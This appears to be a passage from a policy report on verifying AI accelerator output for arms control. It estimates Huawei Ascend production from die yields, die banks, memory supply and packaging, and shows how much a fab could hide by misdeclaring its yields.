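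The Verifier should therefore ask for the test results of every core on every die, as well as the final pass or fail. It could then apply its own rule, such as counting any die with at least 15 working cores as an accelerator die, whatever the designer's plans for it. The designer's programme would still produce these results, but the Prover would have to falsify millions of core measurements in a way that looked like ordinary manufacturing, which is harder than changing one limit.

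### From good dies to working packages

In a four-die package, one defective die makes the other three useless, as Synopsys' *Production Test of System-in-Package with Die-to-Die PHY IP* points out. Cadence, another supplier of chip-design software, adds that the packaging and perhaps an expensive interposer are also lost. Manufacturers therefore try to mount only known good dies, which have already passed a thorough test. If half of the dies on an 80-site wafer work, pairing them untested makes 40 packages, of which about 10 work. Testing first gives 20 working packages.

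Wafer tests miss some faults. If 2% of the dies that pass are bad, about 4% of two-die packages will fail even without assembly errors. Some weak dies also fail only at burn-in, which Grunewald and Phenicie note comes after packaging. A stricter wafer test would catch more of these dies before packaging, lowering the die yield and raising the assembly yield.

For this reason, an inspector should be cautious about checking either yield alone. A die yield of 50% with an assembly yield of 90% gives the same output as 60% with 75%, because both products are 45%. A Prover whose die yield was closely inspected could declare it truthfully and exaggerate its packaging losses instead. If the hypothetical fab from the first example, which assembles 142,500 packages, declared an assembly yield of 85% when the true figure was 90%, it would hide 7,125 accelerators.

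Counting memory stacks can catch a Prover who understates die yield, but not one who overstates packaging losses, because the packages that supposedly failed would explain where the memory went. To check assembly yield, inspectors have to see the failed packages.

The expected number of failures rises with the number of parts. Watson and colleagues assume that each attachment succeeds 99% of the time and that one failure ruins the whole package. Their baseline has 12 pieces on the interposer, counting each memory stack as one, so the assembly yield is 0.99¹², or 88.6%. Doubling the number of pieces reduces it to 78.6%. The memory stacks have their own losses, and the modeled yield is 87.8% for a stack of 12 memory dies on a logic die.

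These are assumptions, not measurements, and small changes to them have a large effect on yield. If each attachment succeeded 98% of the time, the baseline would yield 78.5% instead of 88.6%. A Prover could claim about ten more percentage points of packaging loss by reporting one extra failure in every hundred attachments.

Huawei's 910C combines two compute dies with eight HBM stacks. CSIS put the share that survive packaging at about 75%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. With ten attachments per package, that implies a success rate of about 97.2% per attachment. That rate is plausible for a newer packaging line, but so is 98%, which would mean 82% survive.

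In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculate that China's 13 million HBM stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That is about one 910C for every eight stacks, which leaves no allowance for packages that fail. At a 75% assembly yield, the same stacks would make only about 1.2 million 910Cs if nobody recovered the memory from failed packages.

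Recovering parts from failed packages complicates the count. Patel and colleagues describe how companies supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that the buyers could remove and reuse the memory. If a packaging house can recover memory from its own failed packages, it could record the same stack twice. A manufacturer may also be able to repair a package without taking it apart, and Synopsys mentions circuits that bypass defects after assembly. Some designs may also tolerate a bad connection. The H100's die can work with six memory stacks, but the product uses five. If a manufacturer mounted six, each with a 99% chance of working, at least five would work in 99.9% of packages, compared with 94% for all six. Inspectors would therefore want to know which failures the packaging house repairs and how it records them.

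HBM stacks are also an unreliable guide to the number of accelerators when products use different numbers of them. According to CSET, most 910B grades have four stacks, but the 910B4 appears to have two, so 400 stacks could mean 100 accelerators or 200. Epoch expects the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 to share a compute die, with HBM in only one of them. It puts the version without HBM, the 950PR, at 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, so an inspector who counted only HBM stacks would miss half of the total.

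The number of dies per accelerator seems easier to establish, but documents can also be misleading about it. Early documents for the best 910C listed 50 cores, the equivalent of two complete 25-core dies. CSET found later versions that listed 24, the same as a single 910B1. Epoch nevertheless describes the 910C as having two dies of about 665 square millimetres, so inspectors should open the package rather than rely on the core count. They also need to recognise dummy dies, since the original Ascend 910 contained two that had no circuits and served only to keep the package uniform.

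### Die banks

Detailed measurements at wafer test let a company keep a die bank (a stock of unpackaged dies) instead of finished goods, according to an industry source in Semiconductor Engineering's *Customizing IC Test To Improve Yield And Reliability*. The company can decide later which package each die goes into, and can pair dies of similar performance. Pairing may leave some good dies unpackaged until a match is available.

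A shortage of another part can make the die bank very large. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies that year, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 accelerators, some of them with dies from TSMC, because there was not enough HBM for more. Those shipments needed about 1.5 million dies. If the forecast was right, at least a million dies went into storage in one year, and anyone who estimated SMIC's yield from Huawei's shipments would have put it far too low.

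The bank needs its own balance:

**unaccounted dies = opening bank + dies that passed test − dies packaged − dies scrapped − closing bank**

The result should be zero, but only a physical count can confirm the closing figure, and the dies take up little space. A stock of 100,000 dies of 665 square millimetres contains about 120 kilograms of silicon, as much as 940 whole wafers, and would fit in a few cabinets. With two dies per accelerator, it could produce up to 50,000 accelerators once memory became available. An agreement that counted only finished accelerators would miss this stock. Counting dies when they pass wafer test would include it, and would also make it harder to hide a surplus behind a real shortage of memory.

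Dies can also change grade in storage. Semiconductor Engineering's *Singulated Die Test Ensures Stacked Die Quality As Power Density Rises* lists "die-bank rescreening" among the uses of testing dies one at a time after sawing. Rescreening would normally remove dies that no longer meet the standard, but it can also find usable dies among old rejects. Suppose each core on a 25-core die has a 10% chance of failing and the first product needs 24 working cores. Only about 22 of the 80 dies on a wafer pass. If the designer later launches a 20-core product, about 77 would pass. A wafer with a truthfully declared yield of 27% could then supply another 55 dies years after the fab finalized its records, unless someone had destroyed the rejects.

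## What outside estimates of Huawei's output show

No inspector has counted wafers or rejected dies at SMIC, so analysts have to estimate Huawei's output of Ascend accelerators from leaks, trade data and chips that laboratories have taken apart. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* examines China's output through SMIC's wafer capacity and die yield, the least certain inputs to the basic formula. Analysts have now published enough estimates to show how well this method works without access to the fab.

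### The published totals

Epoch AI's dataset of chip sales includes estimates of Huawei's 2024 shipments that differ by more than a factor of two. The Financial Times put shipments of the Ascend 910B at 200,000, the Chinese news site 36kr at about 400,000, and SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein at 450,000 each. SemiAnalysis also counted about 50,000 of the newer 910C.

The range is wider for 2025. In May of that year, Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, forecast 700,000 Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, put the year's output at 200,000. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Bernstein estimated 700,000, and Patel and colleagues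 at SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000.

For 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs, roughly double the previous year's output (carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, 2025). The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends of all types, and Epoch arrived at the same number.

| Year | Estimator | Published | Accelerators | Basis |
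|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 | Analyst's forecast |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | Government assessment |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 2025 | 700,000 | Analysts' forecast |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Model of die and memory supply |
| 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | Other public estimates, then doubled |
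| 2025 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Mostly SemiAnalysis |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | Chinese-made HBM only |
| 2026 | Bloomberg | September 2025 | 600,000 (910C only) | Huawei's plans |
| 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 1 million (high case 2 million) | Assumed growth |
| 2026 | Epoch | 2026 | 1.5 million | Memory supply and Huawei's plans |
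| 2026 | Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 1.5 million | Huawei's expectations |

The outside estimates of Huawei's output are less independent than they appear. Epoch took its 910C figure for 2025 largely from SemiAnalysis, which gave the most detail. Half of Epoch's total for 2026 comes from a reported plan to make 750,000 units of the 950PR, so Epoch agrees with the Wall Street Journal partly because both rely on Huawei's plans.

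Estimates also change as others repeat them. In December 2025 the Council called 400,000 the highest public estimate for 2025, three months after SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000. The Council said SemiAnalysis had forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's September study forecast a similar number for 2026, if China has to rely on its own memory. The Council may have used a different SemiAnalysis publication or mixed up the years.

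Sources also disagree about the size of Huawei's die bank. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, a million of them surplus. The Council gives their figure as 1.5 million, as if each 910C contained one die. The 805,000 accelerators in the forecast needed about 1.46 million dies, so the Council's figure leaves almost no surplus. An inspector could settle the matter by checking a few storage cabinets.

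### The inputs behind the totals

Very few estimators gave a value for every factor in the formula. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports capacity plans that differ from those SemiAnalysis reports, and Allen's report for CSIS gives the number of dies on a wafer.

| Source | SMIC advanced wafers per month | Share for Ascend | Compute die | Die yield | Compute dies per accelerator |
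|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 (end of 2025), 60,000 (2026), 80,000 (2027) | At most 20,000 wafers | 910B die | Below TSMC's | 1 (910B), 2 (910C) |
| Tom's Hardware | Fivefold rise to 100,000 in two years | – | 950 die | Well below TSMC's | – |
| Mizuho | – | – | 910B die | About 30% | 2 (910C) |
| Allen | – | – | About 80 per wafer | 20% fully functional | 2 (910C) |
| Epoch | – | – | 665 mm² (910C), 400 mm² (950) | – | 2 |

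The capacity figures conflict. A fivefold rise to 100,000 wafers a month implies a starting point of 20,000, less than half of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues call conservative. An earlier SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put SMIC's advanced capacity for 2025 near 50,000. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000 for all processes of 22 nanometres and below, a total that must include the 7-nanometre wafers.

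The 910C uses two dies, and each wafer has 80 die sites. Suppose SMIC can process 20,000 advanced wafers a month and gives a tenth of them to Ascend, with a die yield of 20% and an assembly yield of 75%. SMIC then makes enough dies for 144,000 working accelerators a year. If it can instead process 45,000 wafers a month and gives 20,000 of them to Ascend, with yields of 40% and 80%, the total is about 3.1 million, or 21 times as many. Assembly yield accounts for a factor of 1.07, die yield for 2, capacity for 2.25 and Ascend's share of capacity for 4.4. Capacity and share together account for a tenfold difference in the number of Ascend wafers, which an inspector could count.

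The published totals for Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of only four because they are based more on memory supplies, leaked plans and each other's figures than on wafers.

The formula is no better for estimating Huawei's share of wafer capacity from its output. The 1.46 million dies in 805,000 accelerators would take about 91,000 wafers a year at a die yield of 20%, or 46,000 at 40%, ignoring packaging losses. With a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month, Huawei's share would be 17% or 8%. If Huawei used dies from another foundry, the share could be zero.

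Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies per month, but they probably meant millions per year. With 80 sites per wafer, 20,000 wafers would produce 1.6 million working dies a month if every die worked. At a 30% yield, they would produce 480,000 a month, or 5.8 million a year.

Phone shipments provide a rough check on the share. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin processors since 2023. Epoch gives the area of one recent Kirin die as 137 square millimetres, or about 460 die sites per wafer. If 70% of the dies work, 100 million processors need about 311,000 wafers, or roughly 8,000 a month since August 2023. At a 50% yield, the figure is about 11,000 a month. Either way, most of a monthly capacity of 45,000 wafers is left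 for Ascend and SMIC's other customers, so the check barely narrows the range.

The number of accelerators per wafer also depends on the product. The Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to improve yield at SMIC. By the usual estimate, 143 of these dies fit on a wafer. At a defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives 64 good dies, enough for 32 packages. A wafer of 910C dies would give 21 good dies at the same defect density, enough for about 10 packages. An analyst who knew the exact number of Ascend wafers in 2026 but not the mix of products could therefore be wrong about the number of packages by a factor of three.

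Even the number of dies per accelerator is confusing. A SemiWiki post gives the 950DT four dies. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists two AI dies, which do the computing, and two input/output dies, which handle outside connections. Dividing the number of compute dies by four instead of two would halve the estimated number of accelerators.

According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. If SMIC is doubling its Ascend starts every year, an analyst who assumes a three-month delay instead of eight months will overestimate current output by about a third.

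### Where the yield figures come from

Yield claims for Ascend dies range from below 20% to above 40%. Nobody has published a measured one.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 910B in the "teens and twenties" of percent | Unnamed industry watchers | None given |
| 16 of about 80 910B dies fully functional | Allen's unnamed source, 2025 | A source's word |
| About 30% at SMIC | Mizuho, May 2025 | Analyst's estimate |
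| 910C above 40% | Unnamed trade press | None given |
| Low for large AI dies on SMIC's newer N+3 process | TechInsights | Inference from die size and equipment |

The claims without named sources come from an unsigned website, *The Fab visualizations*. It dates the 40% yield and the line's supposed first profit to early 2026, but press reports of both go back to early 2025. The yield figure may be true, but Huawei or SMIC would also have liked investors and customers to hear it.

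Mizuho's 30% yield estimate has been reported in two ways. Wccftech's *Mizuho* quotes Rakesh as estimating the yield at SMIC, while TechNode presents the figure as the yield of the 910C, which could include packaging losses. If 75% of packages survive assembly, a 30% die yield means that only 22.5% of the silicon ends up in working accelerators, whereas a 30% yield for the whole product implies a die yield of 40%. Two of the competing claims might therefore be equivalent.

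TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* accepts that SMIC can make production-quality phone chips on N+3, but expects low yields for much larger AI dies because the process is new and uses older lithography. TrendForce (2025) reports a similar argument from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. The reasoning is sound but doesn't quantify the drop in yield. Epoch illustrates how large it could be by assuming that a 137-square-millimetre Kirin die yields 70%. At the same defect density, a 665-square-millimetre die would yield 18% under the Poisson model. This is close to the 20% that Allen's source gave for fully functional dies, but it depends on the assumed 70%.

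SMIC's older N+2 process reached volume production in 2023, according to Grunewald and Phenicie, so engineers have had about three years to improve it. Within three quarters of entering mass production, TSMC's 7-nanometre process had few enough defects that more than half of dies the size of the 910B's should have worked. SMIC has very likely made some progress too, but its engineers have had to work with restricted equipment.

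Laboratories have measured the dies, counted their cores and identified the foundry that made them, which requires only a finished accelerator. They can't determine yield this way because it also depends on the dies that never became accelerators, which Huawei and SMIC have.

### The dies from TSMC

US export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. But in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies, which reached Huawei through Sophgo, the Chinese chip company that ordered them. Epoch estimates the purchases at roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers.

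TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, exposed the scheme in October 2024. According to press reports at the time, it found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B, and TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* (Particle.news, 2025). The two Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls.

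A teardown shows where a die came from but not how many others there are. SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs if no packages fail. Lennart Heim, an AI hardware analyst, also estimated about 3 million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Allen's report led to headlines about 2 million dies.

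The reported cost of the wafers gives a partial check on the die estimate. At TSMC's published defect density, about 44 of the 80 dies on a wafer should work, so 2.9 million good dies would need about 66,000 wafers. If those cost $500 million, TSMC charged about $7,600 per wafer. However, in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis put the amount at over $500 million and said he had not been able to confirm it. TSMC's invoices and wafer test maps would give an actual count in place of these estimates.

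An inspector with a perfect wafer balance at SMIC in 2024 and 2025 could still have known little about Huawei's output, because every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those years could have contained only TSMC dies. By SemiAnalysis's figures, those accelerators contained about 2 million dies. If a quarter of the packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.7 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million that TSMC supplied.

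The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that SMIC may have been unable to make the 910C at scale. Its evidence is that the newer 950, which depends on SMIC, has less processing power on paper. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC was producing Ascend dies in volume by 2025. Epoch takes a middle position and thinks that many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. Inspectors could estimate TSMC's share by testing a few hundred accelerators from different months, provided that Huawei did not choose the samples.

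Foreign dies can also make SMIC's yield look much better than it is. Suppose SMIC finished 50,000 Ascend wafers in 2025 and 20% of the dies worked. It would have made 800,000 good dies, while Huawei shipped accelerators containing 1.46 million. Anyone who attributed all of those dies to SMIC would calculate a yield of 36% and might conclude that SMIC had nearly doubled its yield. A growing die bank makes the yield look worse, so a moderate apparent yield could result from two large errors that partly cancel.

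The die-bank balance therefore also needs an entry for dies received from outside. The Verifier would have to apply it at Huawei's stores and packaging houses, because the TSMC dies never passed through SMIC.

The Kessler figure of 200,000 may be less of an outlier than it seems, because Epoch suggests that it could cover only accelerators made entirely within China. If so, a total of 805,000 could also be right, with the other 605,000 containing at most 1.2 million foreign dies. An arms control agreement would have to specify whether it counted all accelerators or only those made entirely within China.

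Huawei may also have sources of chips besides SMIC and TSMC. Patel and colleagues describe fabs that they believe Huawei owns and operates, and mention reports that their combined output could exceed SMIC's within a year. Tom's Hardware also reports two new plants for Huawei, though it is unclear who owns them. Patel and colleagues suspect that Huawei still gets networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would free SMIC's wafers for Ascend.

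### Memory as the limit

Several analysts avoid estimating die yield by counting memory instead. Patel and colleagues argue that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not logic dies, limited Huawei's output in 2025. Samsung alone supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues also note that Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. This fits their argument, though Beijing may have had other reasons for the request.

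Counting memory stacks has its own errors. To estimate how much memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026, Epoch started with 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks, assumed that 80% went to Huawei, and subtracted the memory used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, allowing for an 80% packaging yield. The remainder would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

That remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000. At 90%, it would be enough for 410,000. Changing Huawei's assumed share by ten points changes the estimate by almost half, and nobody outside China knows how the stacks were divided.

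Smuggled memory is even harder to estimate. Two distributors of Samsung chips, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their monthly revenue, and Epoch assumes that revenue above their normal level came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch calls the resulting estimate highly speculative and uses it to add 150,000 910Cs to its 2026 total.

Memory forecasts can also fail because a designer changes the product. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They mentioned that Huawei could use slower memory, but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then built the 950PR, which Epoch believes uses memory of roughly that kind. If so, a cap on HBM agreed in 2025 would not have limited production of the 950PR.

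### Checking against sales

Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 super-nodes based on its 910C accelerator were in operation (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). A super-node is a large group of linked accelerators, and the standard 910C version has 384. If all of them are that size, they contain more than 384,000 910Cs. This is a useful lower bound on Huawei's output, since it leaves out accelerators sold in smaller systems or kept in storage. Inspectors could confirm it by visiting data centres.

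Huawei's revenue figures are a reason for caution about the highest totals. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing these figures by Epoch's totals gives an average of about $9,400 per accelerator in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026, even though the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. Epoch assumes Huawei will make 320,000 units of the 950DT, at about $20,000 each. Those would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other 1.18 million accelerators. Either the 950DT is much cheaper than Epoch assumes, the revenue figure leaves out accelerators that Huawei uses itself, or Epoch's 2026 total of 1.5 million is too high.

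Orders for the 950DT are also hard to reconcile with the lowest forecasts. The SemiWiki post gives a production goal of about 100,000. The business site Inc. Russia reports that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, but gives no completion date. It also says Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, citing a shortage of components. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) says Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up with demand.

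Output is easier to estimate for Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC, because it publishes unit counts. Its 2025 annual report lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, along with growth rates from which Epoch calculated about 25,000 produced and 39,000 sold in 2024. Epoch attributes the 25,000 to Cambricon's main AI accelerator and the other 14,000 sold to small chips for other devices. But the production total is supposed to cover every product, so some of the 14,000 may have been older stock. The company's opening inventory by product would resolve this.

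### What inspectors would learn immediately

Access to SMIC would first remove the largest source of error. Inspectors could use a list of lots by product to count the Ascend wafers on the line, and check the list against randomly chosen boxes. If JP Morgan's eight-month estimate is roughly right, the line holds wafers started over several months, so a single visit would cover much of a year's production. Inspectors would also see the size of the dies and whether the wafers were for the 910C or the 950.

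Inspectors could replace Epoch's chain of assumptions about the stockpile by counting the dies and memory stacks stored at Huawei's packaging houses. Delivery records would show which dies came from SMIC. Inspectors could also open a sample of packages to find TSMC dies missing from the records, but they would need TSMC's help to learn how many had existed.

Die yield would take longer to check. Inspectors could get Huawei's declared figure from wafer test records on the same day, but to verify it they would need to select wafers themselves over several months. If they knew that SMIC had finished 100,000 wafers of 910C dies in a year, they would calculate an output of 600,000 accelerators at a die yield of 20% and 1.2 million at 40%, assuming 80 sites per wafer, two dies per accelerator and an assembly yield of 75%.

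## How large a hidden margin the declared figures leave

Inspectors who know exactly how many wafers a fab has finished can still be wrong about its output by hundreds of thousands of accelerators if they have to trust the die yield it declares. The possible error depends on the yield the Prover declares and on the highest yield the Verifier cannot rule out.

Suppose a fab finishes 5,000 accelerator wafers a month, with 80 die sites on each. The dies measure 665 square millimetres, like those in Huawei's 910C, and each accelerator needs two. In a year the fab finishes 60,000 wafers with 4.8 million die sites. The Prover declares a die yield of 40%, which means 1.92 million working dies and 2.88 million rejects. Leaving out packaging and all other losses for now, the working dies are enough for 960,000 accelerators.

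Each percentage point of yield is 48,000 good dies, enough for 24,000 accelerators. If the true yield is 50%, the fab makes enough dies for 1.2 million accelerators, and the Prover can hide 240,000 of them. It could report its wafer counts, die size and most of its test results truthfully. It would only have to list 480,000 good dies, a tenth of all the dies on its wafers, as rejects.

The Prover would also need 1.92 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory for the 240,000 accelerators, at eight stacks each. That is close to the 2 million stacks that SemiAnalysis expected China's main memory maker to produce in all of 2026. A Verifier who watched the memory supply closely might therefore catch the Prover assembling the hidden accelerators. It would be less likely to catch the Prover storing the dies, which contain only about 580 kilograms of silicon. The stock would grow each year, reaching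 enough dies for 720,000 undeclared accelerators after three years.

### The general formula

Let N be the number of die sites on the finished wafers, k the number of dies per accelerator, Y the declared yield and Y(max) the highest yield the Verifier can't rule out. The declared output is N × Y ÷ k, and the largest output that fits the Verifier's evidence is N × Y(max) ÷ k. The difference is the hidden margin:

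**hidden margin = N × (Y(max) − Y) ÷ k**

Dividing by the declared output cancels N and k:

**hidden margin ÷ declared output = (Y(max) − Y) ÷ Y**

The ratio therefore doesn't depend on the fab's size or the number of dies per accelerator. In the example it is (50 − 40) ÷ 40, or 25%.

Since no yield can exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed **(1 − Y) ÷ Y**, which is the number of declared rejects for each declared good die. The last column below shows a more realistic case, in which the Poisson model holds and the true defect density is 10% lower than the Prover declared.

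| Declared yield | Declared accelerators | Ceiling on hidden accelerators | Ceiling as share of declared output | Hidden if defect density is 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480,000 | 1,920,000 | 400% | 84,000 |
| 40% | 960,000 | 1,440,000 | 150% | 92,000 |
| 60% | 1,440,000 | 960,000 | 67% | 75,000 |
| 80% | 1,920,000 | 480,000 | 25% | 43,000 |

A low-yield process leaves proportionally more room for a hidden margin. At a yield of 20% there are four rejects for every good die, and at 80% there is one for every four. An error of one point of yield is always 24,000 accelerators at this fab, but that is 5% of the declared output at a yield of 20% and 1.25% at 80%. This is a problem for an agreement that includes China, because SMIC probably has lower yields on large dies than TSMC does, and outsiders know less about SMIC's yields.

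The last column behaves differently from the ceiling. Under the Poisson model, a small fractional error r in the defect density changes the yield Y by about r × Y × ln(1/Y), which is largest when Y is 1/e, or about 37%. If a fab's yield improved from 20% to 40%, the hidden margin would therefore fall from 17% to 10% of its output but increase slightly in number of accelerators. The increase matters more than the fall for an agreement that caps the number of accelerators.

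### Which yields the Verifier can rule out

The ceiling assumes that the fab might make no bad dies at all, which nobody believes of a 665-square-millimetre die. Better evidence lowers Y(max). For the example fab, which declares 40%:

| What the Verifier knows besides wafers and die size | Highest yield it can't rule out | Hidden accelerators | Share of declared output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 1,440,000 | 150% |
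| Defect density is no lower than TSMC's at 7 nm in 2019, and defects cluster | 59% | 460,000 | 48% |
| The same density, but defects are scattered at random | 55% | 360,000 | 37% |
| Defect density is at most 10% below the declared figure | 44% | 92,000 | 10% |
| Results of its own tests on 500 random wafers | 42% | 40,000 | 4% |

The two rows for TSMC's defect density differ only in the yield model, which is either the negative binomial with an α of 2 or the Poisson, and that choice alone makes a difference of about 100,000 accelerators. The comparison with TSMC also assumes that the Prover's engineers could not beat TSMC's 2019 figure. That is sensible for a fab with restricted equipment, but a Prover that had beaten the figure would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

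The Verifier could also describe its uncertainty as a probability distribution, as Du and colleagues do for chip designers. They note that designers usually reduce fabrication to a single expected figure, and instead calculate how many good chips a budget will deliver with a given probability. The Verifier would look at the high end of the distribution rather than the low end, which matters to designers because a shortage would delay the product. The same model could serve both, but its result would depend on the range of defect densities and α values put into it. Du and colleagues' range for a 45-nanometre process gave yields of up to 61% for a die of this size, which would leave a margin of about 500,000 accelerators.

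Commercial chipmakers usually keep yield data secret, but particle physicists publish theirs, and their experience suggests how far an honest estimate can miss. The DarkSide-20k dark matter experiment needed 26 square metres of silicon light sensors, and its planners assumed a yield of 80%, based on pre-production wafers. According to *Quality Assurance and Quality Control of the 26 m² SiPM production* (2024), the production wafers yielded 93.2%, so each supplied about 16% more good sensors than planned. A Prover could create such a gap on purpose by truthfully measuring the yield of its first wafers and never updating the figure.

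The error can also go the other way. For the ABCStar, a chip that reads out part of the ATLAS detector at CERN, engineers expected more than 90% of dies to be fully functional, because similar chips made with the same 130-nanometre process had reached that level. The actual figure was 85.88%, which *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) calls roughly in line with expectations. That was close enough for the engineers, who mainly needed to know how many wafers to order, but at the example fab a difference of four percentage points would be nearly 100,000 accelerators.

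These are small chips and sensors made with old processes, so we can't infer the yields of Ascend dies from theirs. But the teams had the designs and the test results, and the manufacturers cooperated with them. A Verifier who infers one product's yield from a similar product will have less information.

### Bad luck is a poor excuse

If the example fab's 4.8 million dies work or fail independently, the standard deviation of the year's total of working dies is about 1,100, or 540 accelerators. A Prover that declares a 40% yield when the true yield is 50% hides 480,000 working dies, or roughly 450 standard deviations, so bad luck could not produce a gap that large at an honest fab.

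Real wafers vary more than this calculation implies. *Characterization of the FE-I4B pixel readout chip production run* (2013) gives results for the first 30 of 90 wafers of another ATLAS chip. The mean yield was 60%, and most wafers fell between 48% and 73%. Three were much lower and one reached 83%. The stated uncertainty on the mean is 2 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between wafers if it is a standard error.

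Even if yield varies by 10 percentage points between lots, the uncertainty across 60,000 wafers is only about 4,900 accelerators, or roughly 2% of the 240,000.

The Verifier's uncertainty about the defect density doesn't average out this way. Doubling production would double the hidden margin but raise the chance variation by only 41%. The Prover doesn't have this uncertainty, because it has the test result for every die.

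### Adding wafers, pass limits and packaging

The example has so far treated the wafer count as exact and ignored packaging. Suppose the Prover also declares an assembly yield of 85%, which reduces the declared output from 960,000 accelerators to 816,000. The table changes one figure at a time to the highest value that a fairly well-informed Verifier might be unable to rule out:

| Figure | Declared | Highest plausible | Extra output | Hidden accelerators |
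|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | 60,000 | 60,600 | 1% | 8,000 |
| Die yield at the declared pass limits | 40% | 50% | 25% | 204,000 |
| Die yield if dies with bad cores also count | 40% | 48% | 20% | 164,000 |
| Assembly yield | 85% | 90% | 6% | 48,000 |

The 1% error on wafers assumes that inspectors can sample boxes, read wafer codes and examine the scrap. The row on bad cores assumes that the declared 40% covers only flawless dies and that cores take up a fifth of the die, as they seem to in the 910B. The Prover could then keep the dies whose only defects are in the cores and use them as slower accelerators.

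The physicists' chips show why a strict pass limit is hard to challenge. Accepting ABCStar dies with minor faults in a few input channels would raise the yield from 85.88% to 89.94%. For the FE-I4B, the limit that most affected yield allowed only 0.2% of a chip's pixels to show an error in any test. The engineers had inherited this limit from an earlier detector, and a looser one might have been just as defensible. DarkSide-20k discarded sensors with badly etched contacts, about 1% of production, rather than risk losing a whole assembled tile later. A Prover could give much the same reason for rejecting dies that work.

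Assembly yield is also hard to judge from general knowledge. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of processors built from many small chips, cites research in which each connection between a chip and its base could work more than 99.99% of the time, yet only 81.46% of chips bonded without a fault because each had over 2,000 connections. Halving the failure rate per connection would raise that to about 90%. An inspector would struggle to tell whether a packaging line should have one bad connection in 10,000 or one in 20,000, so a range of 85% to 90% for the assembly yield may overstate how precisely the Verifier can estimate it.

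If all four figures are at their highest at once, the real output is about 1.25 million accelerators, and the Prover can hide about 437,000 of them, or 54% of the declared output. The sigma-MUF formula, which takes the square root of the sum of the squared percentages, gives only 33%. That formula suits independent measurement errors, which partly cancel, but a Prover can make all its declarations err in the same direction, so the Verifier should multiply the factors instead.

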